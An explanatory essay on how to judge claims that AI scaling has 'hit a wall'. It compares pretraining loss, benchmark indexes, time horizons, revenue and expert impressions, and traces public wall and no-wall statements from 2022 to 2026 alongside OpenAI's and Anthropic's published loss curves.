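# Choosing outcome measures to judge claims that AI scaling has stalled

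## What it means to say AI scaling has stalled

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a model by increasing three quantities: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, and the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, grew out of this approach.

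Since 2022, commentators, researchers and company leaders have repeatedly said that AI scaling has hit a wall. A wall claim is a public statement that AI progress from scaling has stopped or sharply slowed, and a no-wall claim denies this. Deciding which claims came true requires choosing an outcome measure, the quantity used to settle the question. The many possible measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model in the same year.

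### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers also call it log-perplexity.

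A scaling law is an empirical curve that links this loss to parameters, data and compute. An online textbook chapter, *Scaling Laws*, describes the relation as close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, provided both axes are logarithmic. That regularity has a practical use: a team can fit the line on a series of small, cheap models and then bet a year of computing time on where the line will be for a large one. In symbols, with L for loss and C for compute,

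L = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that the team estimates from its small runs. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Starting from a loss of 1.00, three successive tenfold increases bring it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. The steps shrink a little each time, while the bill has gone up a thousandfold.

Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law. On ordinary axes, the loss curve flattens even when the scaling law holds perfectly, so flattening alone doesn't show that the law has broken. A large model whose loss was well above the predicted value would be evidence of a break. People who say scaling has stalled may instead mean that the law still holds but nobody can afford the next tenfold increase in scale, or that loss keeps falling as predicted but nothing useful comes of it.

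The scaling law has no bearing on that last complaint because it forecasts only loss. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks perceived real-world performance, but points out that it measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks. The formula can't be used to work out whether a model with a loss of 0.80 can fix a bug or design an experiment. Researchers have tried to extend the curves to forecast scores on particular tests, with more success on some tests than others.

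### Three places to spend compute

For several years, "scaling" in practice meant scaling up pretraining. Developers can now also use compute at two later stages, and many arguments about whether scaling has stalled go wrong on this point.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, thinks the other methods in use mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

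After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good answers or completed tasks. Kaplan says that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants at this stage, among other things. Raschka says that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model, through which it uses tools) lets it apply that knowledge.

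Finally, scaling can happen when a model is used. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and longer reasoning uses more compute. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in their late 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, call this inference scaling, as opposed to model scaling. The term also covers methods that generate many solutions with an unchanged model and rank them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented a system that automatically chooses when to answer quickly and when to think longer.

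Extra reasoning helped more on some tasks than others. In the early evidence on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, Narayanan and colleagues saw large gains on exams in mathematics and physics, smaller ones in biology and negligible ones in English. They expected this pattern because long reasoning should help most when a problem has a clear correct answer. Reasoning cannot supply a language's idioms if the model was never exposed to them. Someone who used o1 mainly for prose and someone who used it for physics could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, from their own experience, about whether progress had stopped.

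Loss reflects only the first of the three uses. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used to make this point. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. Anyone tracking only loss would have concluded that progress had stopped. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Its exact share is hard to determine because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out, heavier reinforcement learning, more compute at the time of use and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

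The same pattern held at OpenAI for more than one generation of models. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the company's published losses show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. It would have been defensible to say that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI in those years, but not that AI had stalled.

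Compute is also not the only thing that improves models. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, far below what outsiders had assumed. Algorithms had improved faster than raw compute had grown. If developers improve a model by finding a better training method at the same cost, then on a strict reading of "progress from scaling", scaling contributed nothing, even though the model is better.

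### Six families of measure

People who make or dispute wall claims draw on six kinds of evidence:

- Pretraining loss, as above, tracks how badly a pretrained model predicts unseen text.
- Benchmark scores give the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right, and indexes such as the ECI merge many benchmarks into one number.
- Preference ratings come from people who see two models' answers side by side and vote for the better one.
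- Task length, usually in the form of a time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate; episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.
- Revenue and usage show how much customers pay for AI and how much they use it.
- Expert impressions are the judgements of people who know the field, from a passing remark about a new model to careful hand-grading of its work.

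### Better, and how much better

Two students take a ten-question mathematics test. One gets 6 right and the other gets 4. The first student has 50% more marks, but few people would conclude that this student is 50% better at mathematics. If the examiner had swapped two easy questions for two very hard ones, the same students might have scored 4 and 2, and the first would have had 100% more marks even though neither student had changed.

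What the test does support is an order: the first student is probably better. A scale that gives an order and nothing more is an ordinal scale. On an interval scale equal steps also mean equal amounts. Degrees Celsius work this way, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. (A statement such as "50% better" asks for still more, namely a true zero. Celsius has none, and 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.)

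A measure only has to rank models correctly to show that this year's best model is better than last year's. Showing that progress is slowing means comparing the sizes of gains, so each point on the measure must also represent the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale.

| Year | Right answers | Gain in points | Wrong answers | Errors divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | | 50% | |
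| 2 | 80% | 30 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 15 | 5% | 4 |

Progress halved in the third year when measured in points gained, but sped up when measured by the percentage drop in errors. Both measures use the same answers from the same models and rank the three years in the same order.

If the three yearly scores are m1, m2 and m3, and m2 is higher than m1, it stays higher under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. But whether the second gain, m3 − m2, is smaller than the first, m2 − m1, can change unless the rescaling only multiplies every score by a positive constant and adds another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Anyone who says "slowing" or "accelerating" has therefore chosen a scale and treated its steps as equal, often without noticing.

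Claims that scaling has not stalled carry the same burden of proof. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is a meaningful finding about loss on that particular test text, but it would show a sevenfold acceleration in ability only if a drop of 0.01 corresponded to the same gain in ability at a loss of 0.78 as at 0.90, and nobody has shown that it does.

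The same caution applies to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Reading this as a claim about general ability assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of ability at the bottom as at the top. Epoch AI also checked for an acceleration on other measures, and one of the four it tried, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, rose at a constant rate throughout.

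A claim that progress has stopped is easier to test than a claim that it has slowed. If the best score on a test with plenty of room for improvement has not risen for two years, it has not risen on any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order, so there is no need to settle whether equal score gains represent equal progress. A single clear new record would refute the claim. "Sharply slowed" is vaguer, and its defenders can always dismiss a run of new records as small gains.

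Even ranking two models depends on the choice of measure, though. In the figures that Faisal reports, GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876, which is lower and so better than o3's, but o3 has the better index score, 149 against 137. Someone who claims only that models are "better than last year" therefore still has to say which measure they are using.

### From the number to what people care about

Drawing the conclusion people want from a measurement takes two steps. The first goes from the number to the thing it is supposed to measure, such as from a score on a set of coding problems to programming skill. The second goes from that thing to what people care about, such as whether useful software gets written faster. A rough ranking usually holds through both steps, but the size of a difference or the speed of a change carries over only if the quantities in each step are very closely related,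 which is rare for AI.

A flat score doesn't support the claim that scaling has stalled if the score flattened because of the test rather than the models. The usual cause is saturation, where the best models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish them. If scores rise from 60% to 97% and then level off, the models have few questions left to get right, but they may still be improving as fast as before.

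An error at the second step is a wrong conclusion drawn from an accurate number. For example, the pretrained models behind GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, meaning they predicted text about equally well, but the finished products differed greatly in what they could do.

Claims that scaling has not stalled can fail here too. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to judge models' fixes to real software problems. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing fixes that recent AI agents wrote. The score therefore overstates how much usable work the agents do, even though it counts passing fixes correctly. But it misstates how fast usable work has grown only if the rejected share has changed, because with a constant share, usable work grows at the same rate as the score.

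Narayanan and colleagues go further and call the link between capability and real-world usefulness "extremely weak". One of their reasons is that a model may be able to do a task but fail too often to be used unsupervised. Their hypothetical example is a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. Another reason is that companies need time to build products around a new ability, and customers need time to adopt them. They note that web technology had mostly settled by the mid-1990s, but realising the potential of web applications took another one or two decades. If AI follows that course, its usefulness could keep growing for years after the models stop improving. Rising sales would then refute the claim that usefulness has hit a wall without showing whether capability has.

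## Stating the claim exactly, and which measure each side relied on

Nobody can check the sentence "AI has hit a wall" as it stands, because it leaves four things open:

- what has stalled, which could be pretraining, the models that companies release, the usefulness of those models or the profits they bring in;
- per unit of what, since one person may count progress per year and another per unit of compute, per dollar or per model generation;
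- compared with what, which could be the past rate of progress, a forecast or a hope;
- over which period.

A complete version of the claim that scaling has stalled might read, "From March 2023 to November 2024, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowered the loss by a smaller percentage than it had from 2020 to 2023." Anyone with the training records could determine whether this is true. Public statements on either side are rarely this complete, so anyone judging them has to fill in the missing parts from the evidence the speaker offered, and should note which parts they added.

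### One lab, several verdicts

The unit matters more than it seems. Suppose a lab multiplies its compute by ten every two years. This is close to the real pace, since Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on the field, estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The lab's loss follows the scaling law exactly, with the exponent of 0.05 used earlier. After two years, the lab also adds reinforcement learning, which raises its score on a fixed test.

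| | Start | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Pretraining loss | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Test score | 20 | 30 | 50 |

In the first two years the lab bought 9 extra units of compute, and each lowered the loss by about 0.012. In the next two years it bought 90, and each lowered the loss by about 0.001. The reduction in loss per unit of compute therefore fell by more than 90%. Yet each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by the same 11%, so the scaling law held. If the test score is a fair guide to capability, the yearly gain in capability doubled from 5 points to 10. All three measures describe the same lab over the same four years, and their results don't contradict each other.

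A real chart, which OpenAI published when it launched o1, could be read in the same two ways. It plotted the model's technical test score on an ordinary axis against compute on a logarithmic one. The line shows steady gains, but Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a newsletter post from November 2024, points out that on such axes compute grows exponentially while the score grows linearly. OpenAI also left the absolute amounts of compute off the axis, so outsiders couldn't work out how much compute the next few points would take.

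### Marcus in 2022: comprehension, not prediction

*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) made the best-known claim that AI progress was stalling. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and now professor emeritus at New York University, published it in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is the technique behind all large language models.

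Marcus argued that loss was the wrong thing to measure, though he didn't dispute that the scaling laws had described it correctly so far. Loss measures how well a model predicts words, and he thought AI lacked "genuine comprehension". As one example, he cited GPT-3's response to a prompt about a thirsty person who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The model continued the story by having the person drink it and die. The continuation was fluent, but most people know that mixing the two juices is harmless.

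In the essay, Marcus also cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 had started to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found bigger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. He added that the scaling laws were observations, not laws of nature, and might stop holding, as Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, arguably had. He was more cautious in the text than in the title, writing that deep learning was "perhaps" near a point of diminishing returns.

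The full claim is that, over roughly the preceding year, comprehension and reliability had stopped improving much with model size, relative to what trustworthy AI would need. A falling loss curve does not refute this, because Marcus had set loss aside at the start. The claim's weak point is "comprehension", which has no agreed test, so a defender can reply that a model passed any given test without understanding. A fair judge would use the testable measures the essay names, such as truthfulness and common-sense reasoning.

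The replies were less exact than the essay. Marcus (2025) collects some of them in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". These replies are hard to judge as rebuttals because neither mentions a quantity that could have gone up or down.

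### November 2024: one model, one stage of training

In November 2024, doubts about scaling began to come from inside the AI industry. The Information, a technology news site, opened a story by reporting that the number of people using AI products was soaring while improvement in the underlying language models appeared to be slowing. Most retellings left out the growth in users and repeated only the slowdown.

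The report, which Obsolete quotes at length, drew its main evidence from Orion, an OpenAI model still in development. Altman had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship model. Some employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One employee thought it was better at language but possibly no better at coding.

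The claim here is about the quality of a single unreleased model, Orion, and the measure is the impressions of a few people who had tried it. They are set against two baselines, Altman's forecast and the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the comparison is per model generation rather than per year. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out almost three years apart, whereas OpenAI reportedly planned to release Orion in early 2025, a little under two years after GPT-4. A gain about two-thirds as large would therefore have kept up the yearly pace. "Far smaller" probably means less than two-thirds, so progress also slowed per year, but by less than it did per generation.

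The claim began as a report of a smaller gain from one company's model, and became stronger and broader as others repeated it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened by saying that language model development seemed to have hit a ceiling, which implies no further gain, and extended the slowdown to the whole industry.

Days later, Hu and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, according to Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence. This is the period's most precise claim about what had stalled, but it does not specify the measure. "Results" could mean loss, test scores or the feel of the finished model, and "plateaued" is the reporters' paraphrase. Sutskever's directly quoted words are less precise. He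 called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said everyone was now looking for the next thing. He also said that scaling "the right thing" mattered more than ever, which suggests he did not think scaling was over.

Hu and Tong also reported that researchers at major labs had met delays and disappointing results in trying to outdo GPT-4. Some of the causes they list, such as hardware failures in long training runs and electricity shortages, have no bearing on whether a bigger model would be better once it was finished. Narayanan and colleagues likewise argue that a lab might hold back a larger model because the run failed technically, because the model was underwhelming, or because engineers were still trying to improve it through later training. It is therefore easy to verify that no lab has released a much better model, but this is poor evidence about scaling.

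Other remarks from those weeks make it even less clear what was supposed to have stalled. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Marcus quotes, said current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". His remark is partly about competing models reaching similar levels, which can happen while all of them improve. The 2026 AI Index finds leading models nearly indistinguishable from one another and still calls progress rapid.

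Obsolete's author, who had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation would bring a smaller jump, summarized the situation as plateauing returns to scaling up pretraining. The post distinguishes this from deep learning in general hitting a wall, and its author expected capabilities to keep improving, though more slowly than over the previous dozen years.

### The replies: a wider meaning of scaling

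Altman replied in a post on X in mid-November 2024 that "there is no wall". He specified none of the four parts. The best guide to what he meant is what his company was doing. According to The Decoder, Altman had said earlier that month that OpenAI would concentrate on o1 and its successors. A few days before his post, an OpenAI employee had responded to the Orion story by saying that there were now two dimensions of scaling, training time and inference time, and that the older kind was "absolutely still a thing" (the Marketing AI Institute reproduces the message). The strongest form of the no-wall claim is therefore that developers can still get a better model by using more compute at whichever stage helps most. Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* likewise argued that pretraining is only one part of developing an AI system.

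That claim is compatible with Sutskever's, which concerned pretraining alone.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to saying so the following month, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Clark granted that the wall was real "in a very narrow sense", because larger models had been gaining less on challenging benchmarks than their predecessors had. In a larger sense he thought it false, because the techniques behind OpenAI's o3 meant that scaling was continuing and the curve had, if anything, steepened. He said the compute spent on a model after training now had to be counted along with the compute spent during it. His concession is the most precisely specified statement from the no-wall side at the time, since it gives an object (larger models), a measure (benchmark scores) and a baseline (earlier models' gains). His claim about the curve is less clear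 because he doesn't say what is on its axes. A curve of scores against years can steepen while one of scores against total compute flattens.

Narayanan and colleagues, writing in December, took neither side. They held that "scaling as usual" had ended with models of GPT-4's class, because those models had already used most of the readily available data. But they called it premature to declare model scaling dead, since new sources of data might revive it, such as YouTube videos themselves instead of transcripts. Their claim is about an input, the supply of easy text, so it could be correct even in a year when models improved faster than ever. They also thought reasonable people could disagree about whether progress had already slowed, because "capability" depends so heavily on how one measures it.

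Each side's motives bear on its choice of measure. At OpenAI, Sutskever had helped a company that needed to raise money for ever larger models. At Safe Superintelligence, he had far less capital than his competitors, so he stood to gain if investors came to see new ideas as the scarce resource. The labs could admit to trouble with larger models without embarrassment once o1 gave them something else to scale. These motives explain why Sutskever talked about pretraining and OpenAI's staff talked about inference, but they don't make either side's statement false.

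### 2026: money and inputs

By 2026, some of the most prominent claims that AI had hit a wall had little to do with what models could do. In *AI Is Slowing Down*, Zitron (2026) asks whether AI companies can earn enough to pay for the data centres and computing contracts they have signed up for, although the title sounds like a claim about technology. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the industry, uses as his baseline the revenue he argues AI needs to sustain itself, at least $3 trillion by the end of 2030. He multiplies 190 gigawatts of planned data centres by a cost of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, a figure he takes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and gets a total of $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. The correct product is $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion, which would help his case.

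The strongest form of the argument is that revenue can grow very fast and still fall short, because the industry has committed to spending that only faster growth could cover. Better models would weaken this argument only if customers paid more for them.

Stanford published both a claim that AI had hit a wall and a claim that it hadn't in the same year. In April, the AI Index said that AI capability "is not plateauing. It is accelerating", citing benchmark results and adoption figures. Performance on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software fixes, had risen from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year, and 88% of organisations were using AI. The benchmark gain supports "not plateauing" well. But "accelerating" needs a comparison with the previous year's gain, and adoption measures how widely AI is used, not how capable it is.

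The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which convenes a panel of experts every five years, published its third report in November. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's twelve takeaways. The first is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is running into constraints on data and compute, which pushes the frontier towards reasoning and compute at the time of use. The last is that the pace of AI development over those five years has been unprecedented, and that the next five should be as surprising if the pace holds.

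The AI Index made a claim about test scores and use, while the AI100 panel made one about the supply and price of inputs. Stanford has therefore not reversed itself since April, although the headline of Constantin (2026), *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, might suggest that it has. Constantin's article explains the constraints as a shortage of new high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who sat on both the AI100 panel and the AI Index's steering committee, could have agreed with both claims without inconsistency. The AI100 report also makes a separate financial claim, that AI "is not yet paying its way".

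Marcus (2026) published *The great Generative AI unraveling* three days later. His evidence is mostly financial: elusive profits, price wars, studies that find no return on companies' investment in AI, and falling valuations, with Nvidia's shares down 29% in six months. He still raises reliability, complaining that the systems remain poor at following instructions. He concedes that capability may be improving but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He now measures AI in dollars, and his baseline is what investors have paid.

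In the table, "implied" marks a measure taken from the speaker's evidence or circumstances.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Camp | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, in Nautilus | March 2022 | Scaling is starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense | Wall | Stated: comprehension and reliability, not word prediction |
| The Information | November 2024 | Improvement in the models behind ChatGPT appears to be slowing | Wall | Stated: employees' impressions of Orion |
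| Sutskever, in Hu and Tong | November 2024 | Results from scaling up pretraining have plateaued | Wall, for pretraining | Implied: quality of pretrained models |
| Altman | November 2024 | "There is no wall" | No-wall | Implied: performance of reasoning models |
| Clark, in Willison | December 2024 | The wall is real for larger models, not for scaling as a whole | No-wall | Stated: scores on hard benchmarks |
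| Narayanan and colleagues | December 2024 | "Scaling as usual" is over; model scaling may not be | Neither | Stated: supply of readily available data |
| Marcus | February 2025 | Pure scaling has failed to produce human-level general AI | Wall | Stated: arrival of such AI; errors in new models |
| Stanford HAI | April 2026 | Capability is accelerating | No-wall | Stated: benchmark scores and adoption |
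| Zitron | June 2026 | AI is slowing down and cannot afford to | Wall, financial | Implied: revenue against spending commitments |
| AI100 panel, in Smith | November 2026 | Scaling is meeting data and compute limits, yet the pace is unprecedented | Both | Implied: supply and cost of inputs; the panel's judgement of pace |
| Marcus | November 2026 | The economics of generative AI are coming apart | Wall, financial | Stated: profits, valuations, returns, reliability |

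### Who changed measure

Marcus has consistently raised reliability in his writing on the subject. Two years after the Nautilus essay, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he said he would raise the same concerns again. His financial argument also dates back to August 2023, when he first warned that generative AI might prove a commercial dud.

Marcus's baseline did change. By February 2025 his claim was that "pure scaling" had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across intellectual work. He had grounds for choosing that target, because enthusiasts had set it. He quotes Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declaring in 2022 that the game was over and only scale remained, and Elon Musk predicting AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Errors in Grok 3, a model from Musk's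 company with 15 times the compute of its predecessor, were relevant evidence for judging those forecasts.

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus describes the 2022 essay as an explanation of why scaling wouldn't reach AGI. That description keeps the essay's long-range argument but omits its more testable part, the report that bigger models were already faltering on particular measures. The AGI claim is much harder to refute, because models could improve every month for ten years without disproving it, provided they stopped short of AGI. Limiting the claim to "pure" scaling makes it harder still to refute, because a model that owes its success to reinforcement learning or long reasoning doesn't count.

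Those who denied that scaling had hit a wall shifted their claim from pretraining to compute of every kind. Hu and Tong recall that technology companies had said publicly for two years that adding data and computing power to current models would reliably improve them. After November 2024, "scaling continues" also covered reasoning at the time of use. Altman shifted his emphasis within six months from a forecast about Orion to a strategy built around o1. Widening the term was reasonable because the new methods did turn compute into better answers, but o1's results can't show that a forecast about Orion was right. OpenAI also returned to the older measure in 2026, when Pachocki published its pretraining losses.

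Sutskever is a simpler case. He had been among the best-known advocates of scaling up pretraining. By 2024 he had changed his verdict, but he was still talking about pretraining, so readers can compare his earlier and later statements directly.

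## Pretraining loss

When Sutskever said in 2024 that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, he left the measure open. The most direct candidate is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens the formula is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. The line of code "return total / count" has four tokens. Suppose a model gives them these probabilities:

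| Token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| total | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| / | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| count | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The last column averages 0.66, which is the model's loss on this line. About 60% of the total comes from "count". If a better model raised only the probability of "count", from 0.2 to 0.4, the loss would fall to 0.48.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.66 gives a perplexity of 1.93, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two equally likely tokens. People use the two terms loosely, and a chart titled "perplexity" often shows its logarithm, the loss.

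Loss can also be expressed as the size of a compressed file. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) notes that minimizing next-token loss is equivalent to minimizing the length of the encoding needed to store the text. Dividing the loss by 0.693 gives bits per token. A million tokens of OpenAI's test code would compress to roughly 164 kilobytes at GPT-4's loss of about 0.91, and to about 137 kilobytes at the 0.761 loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model in November 2026.

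### Why outsiders had to wait

Pretraining loss is the measure closest to the original scaling laws because it is what they forecast. Developers relied on it internally for years. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes a team that insisted on using loss and perplexity rather than task-based benchmarks and thought of pretraining as compression.

Outsiders could calculate the loss of models whose developers publish the weights, but not of the leading closed models. The calculation requires probabilities from the base model, which is the model straight after pretraining, and companies mostly sell access to versions that have been trained further. It also requires text that the model has never trained on, since a model can score well on a memorised page without being good at predicting new text. For models trained on much of the public internet, the safest source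 of such text is a company's private files.

Companies also had a commercial reason to keep their figures secret. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's "took some consideration" because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Before he published them, people arguing about pretraining had to rely on leaks and their impressions of finished products.

### OpenAI's curve

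On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The table combines values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 (Synced). The last column gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

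| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Cotra and Denain left out the unreleased model when they fitted their two lines, which fall by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now estimates the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

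The first of those lines averages over two different periods. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in at most about fifteen months. At the line's average rate of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. The loss then barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, before falling quickly again in 2026. The 2026 pace is at most about two and a half times as fast as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but far more than seven times as fast as the flat period.

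GPT-4.5 is the exception within the flat stretch. Its loss is about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, which Don't Worry About the Vase attributes to GPT-4.5 being larger. OpenAI could therefore still get a lower loss from a bigger model in early 2025. It then built o3 and its successors up to GPT-5.2 with roughly the same loss as before GPT-4.5, and steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

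### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December 2026. 机器之心 gives these values from the charts:

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
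| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, and as Faisal reports, only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't mean that it predicts text three times as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

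机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as markedly steeper in 2026. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.029 in fourteen months, or about 0.025 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year. The second rate is probably too high, because the chart places released models at their release dates, often well after pretraining ended, but places unreleased models without that delay.

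Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

If pretraining had reached a general limit in 2023, Anthropic's loss should have stopped falling too. Some of Anthropic's early gains may have come from catching up with OpenAI, but that is a weaker explanation for the 10% drop between February 2025 and April 2026. The long flat stretch in OpenAI's loss looks more like the result of one company's problems or choices than a limit on the method.

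### What a flat curve leaves open

A scaling law relates loss to compute, and both companies published loss against time. On a chart with dates along the bottom, a flat stretch could mean that larger training runs stopped helping, or that the company never finished or published a larger one. Compute separates these cases:

| Loss over time | Compute per training run | What follows |
|---|---|---|
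| Flat | Rose tenfold, same methods | Scaling has stopped lowering the loss |
| Flat | Stayed the same | Nobody has tested scaling |
| Falling | Rose, and loss followed the old law | Scaling works as before |
| Falling | Stayed the same | Methods improved without scaling |

GPT-4.5 shows why the missing compute column matters. Its loss is 3.1% below GPT-4o's. If it used twice as much compute as GPT-4o, the exponent b in the scaling law is about 0.045, close to the 0.05 in the earlier illustration. If it used ten times as much, b is about 0.014, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 3%, compared with 11% in the illustration. OpenAI hasn't published either model's compute, so people can choose an estimate that supports whichever view they hold on whether pretraining had stalled.

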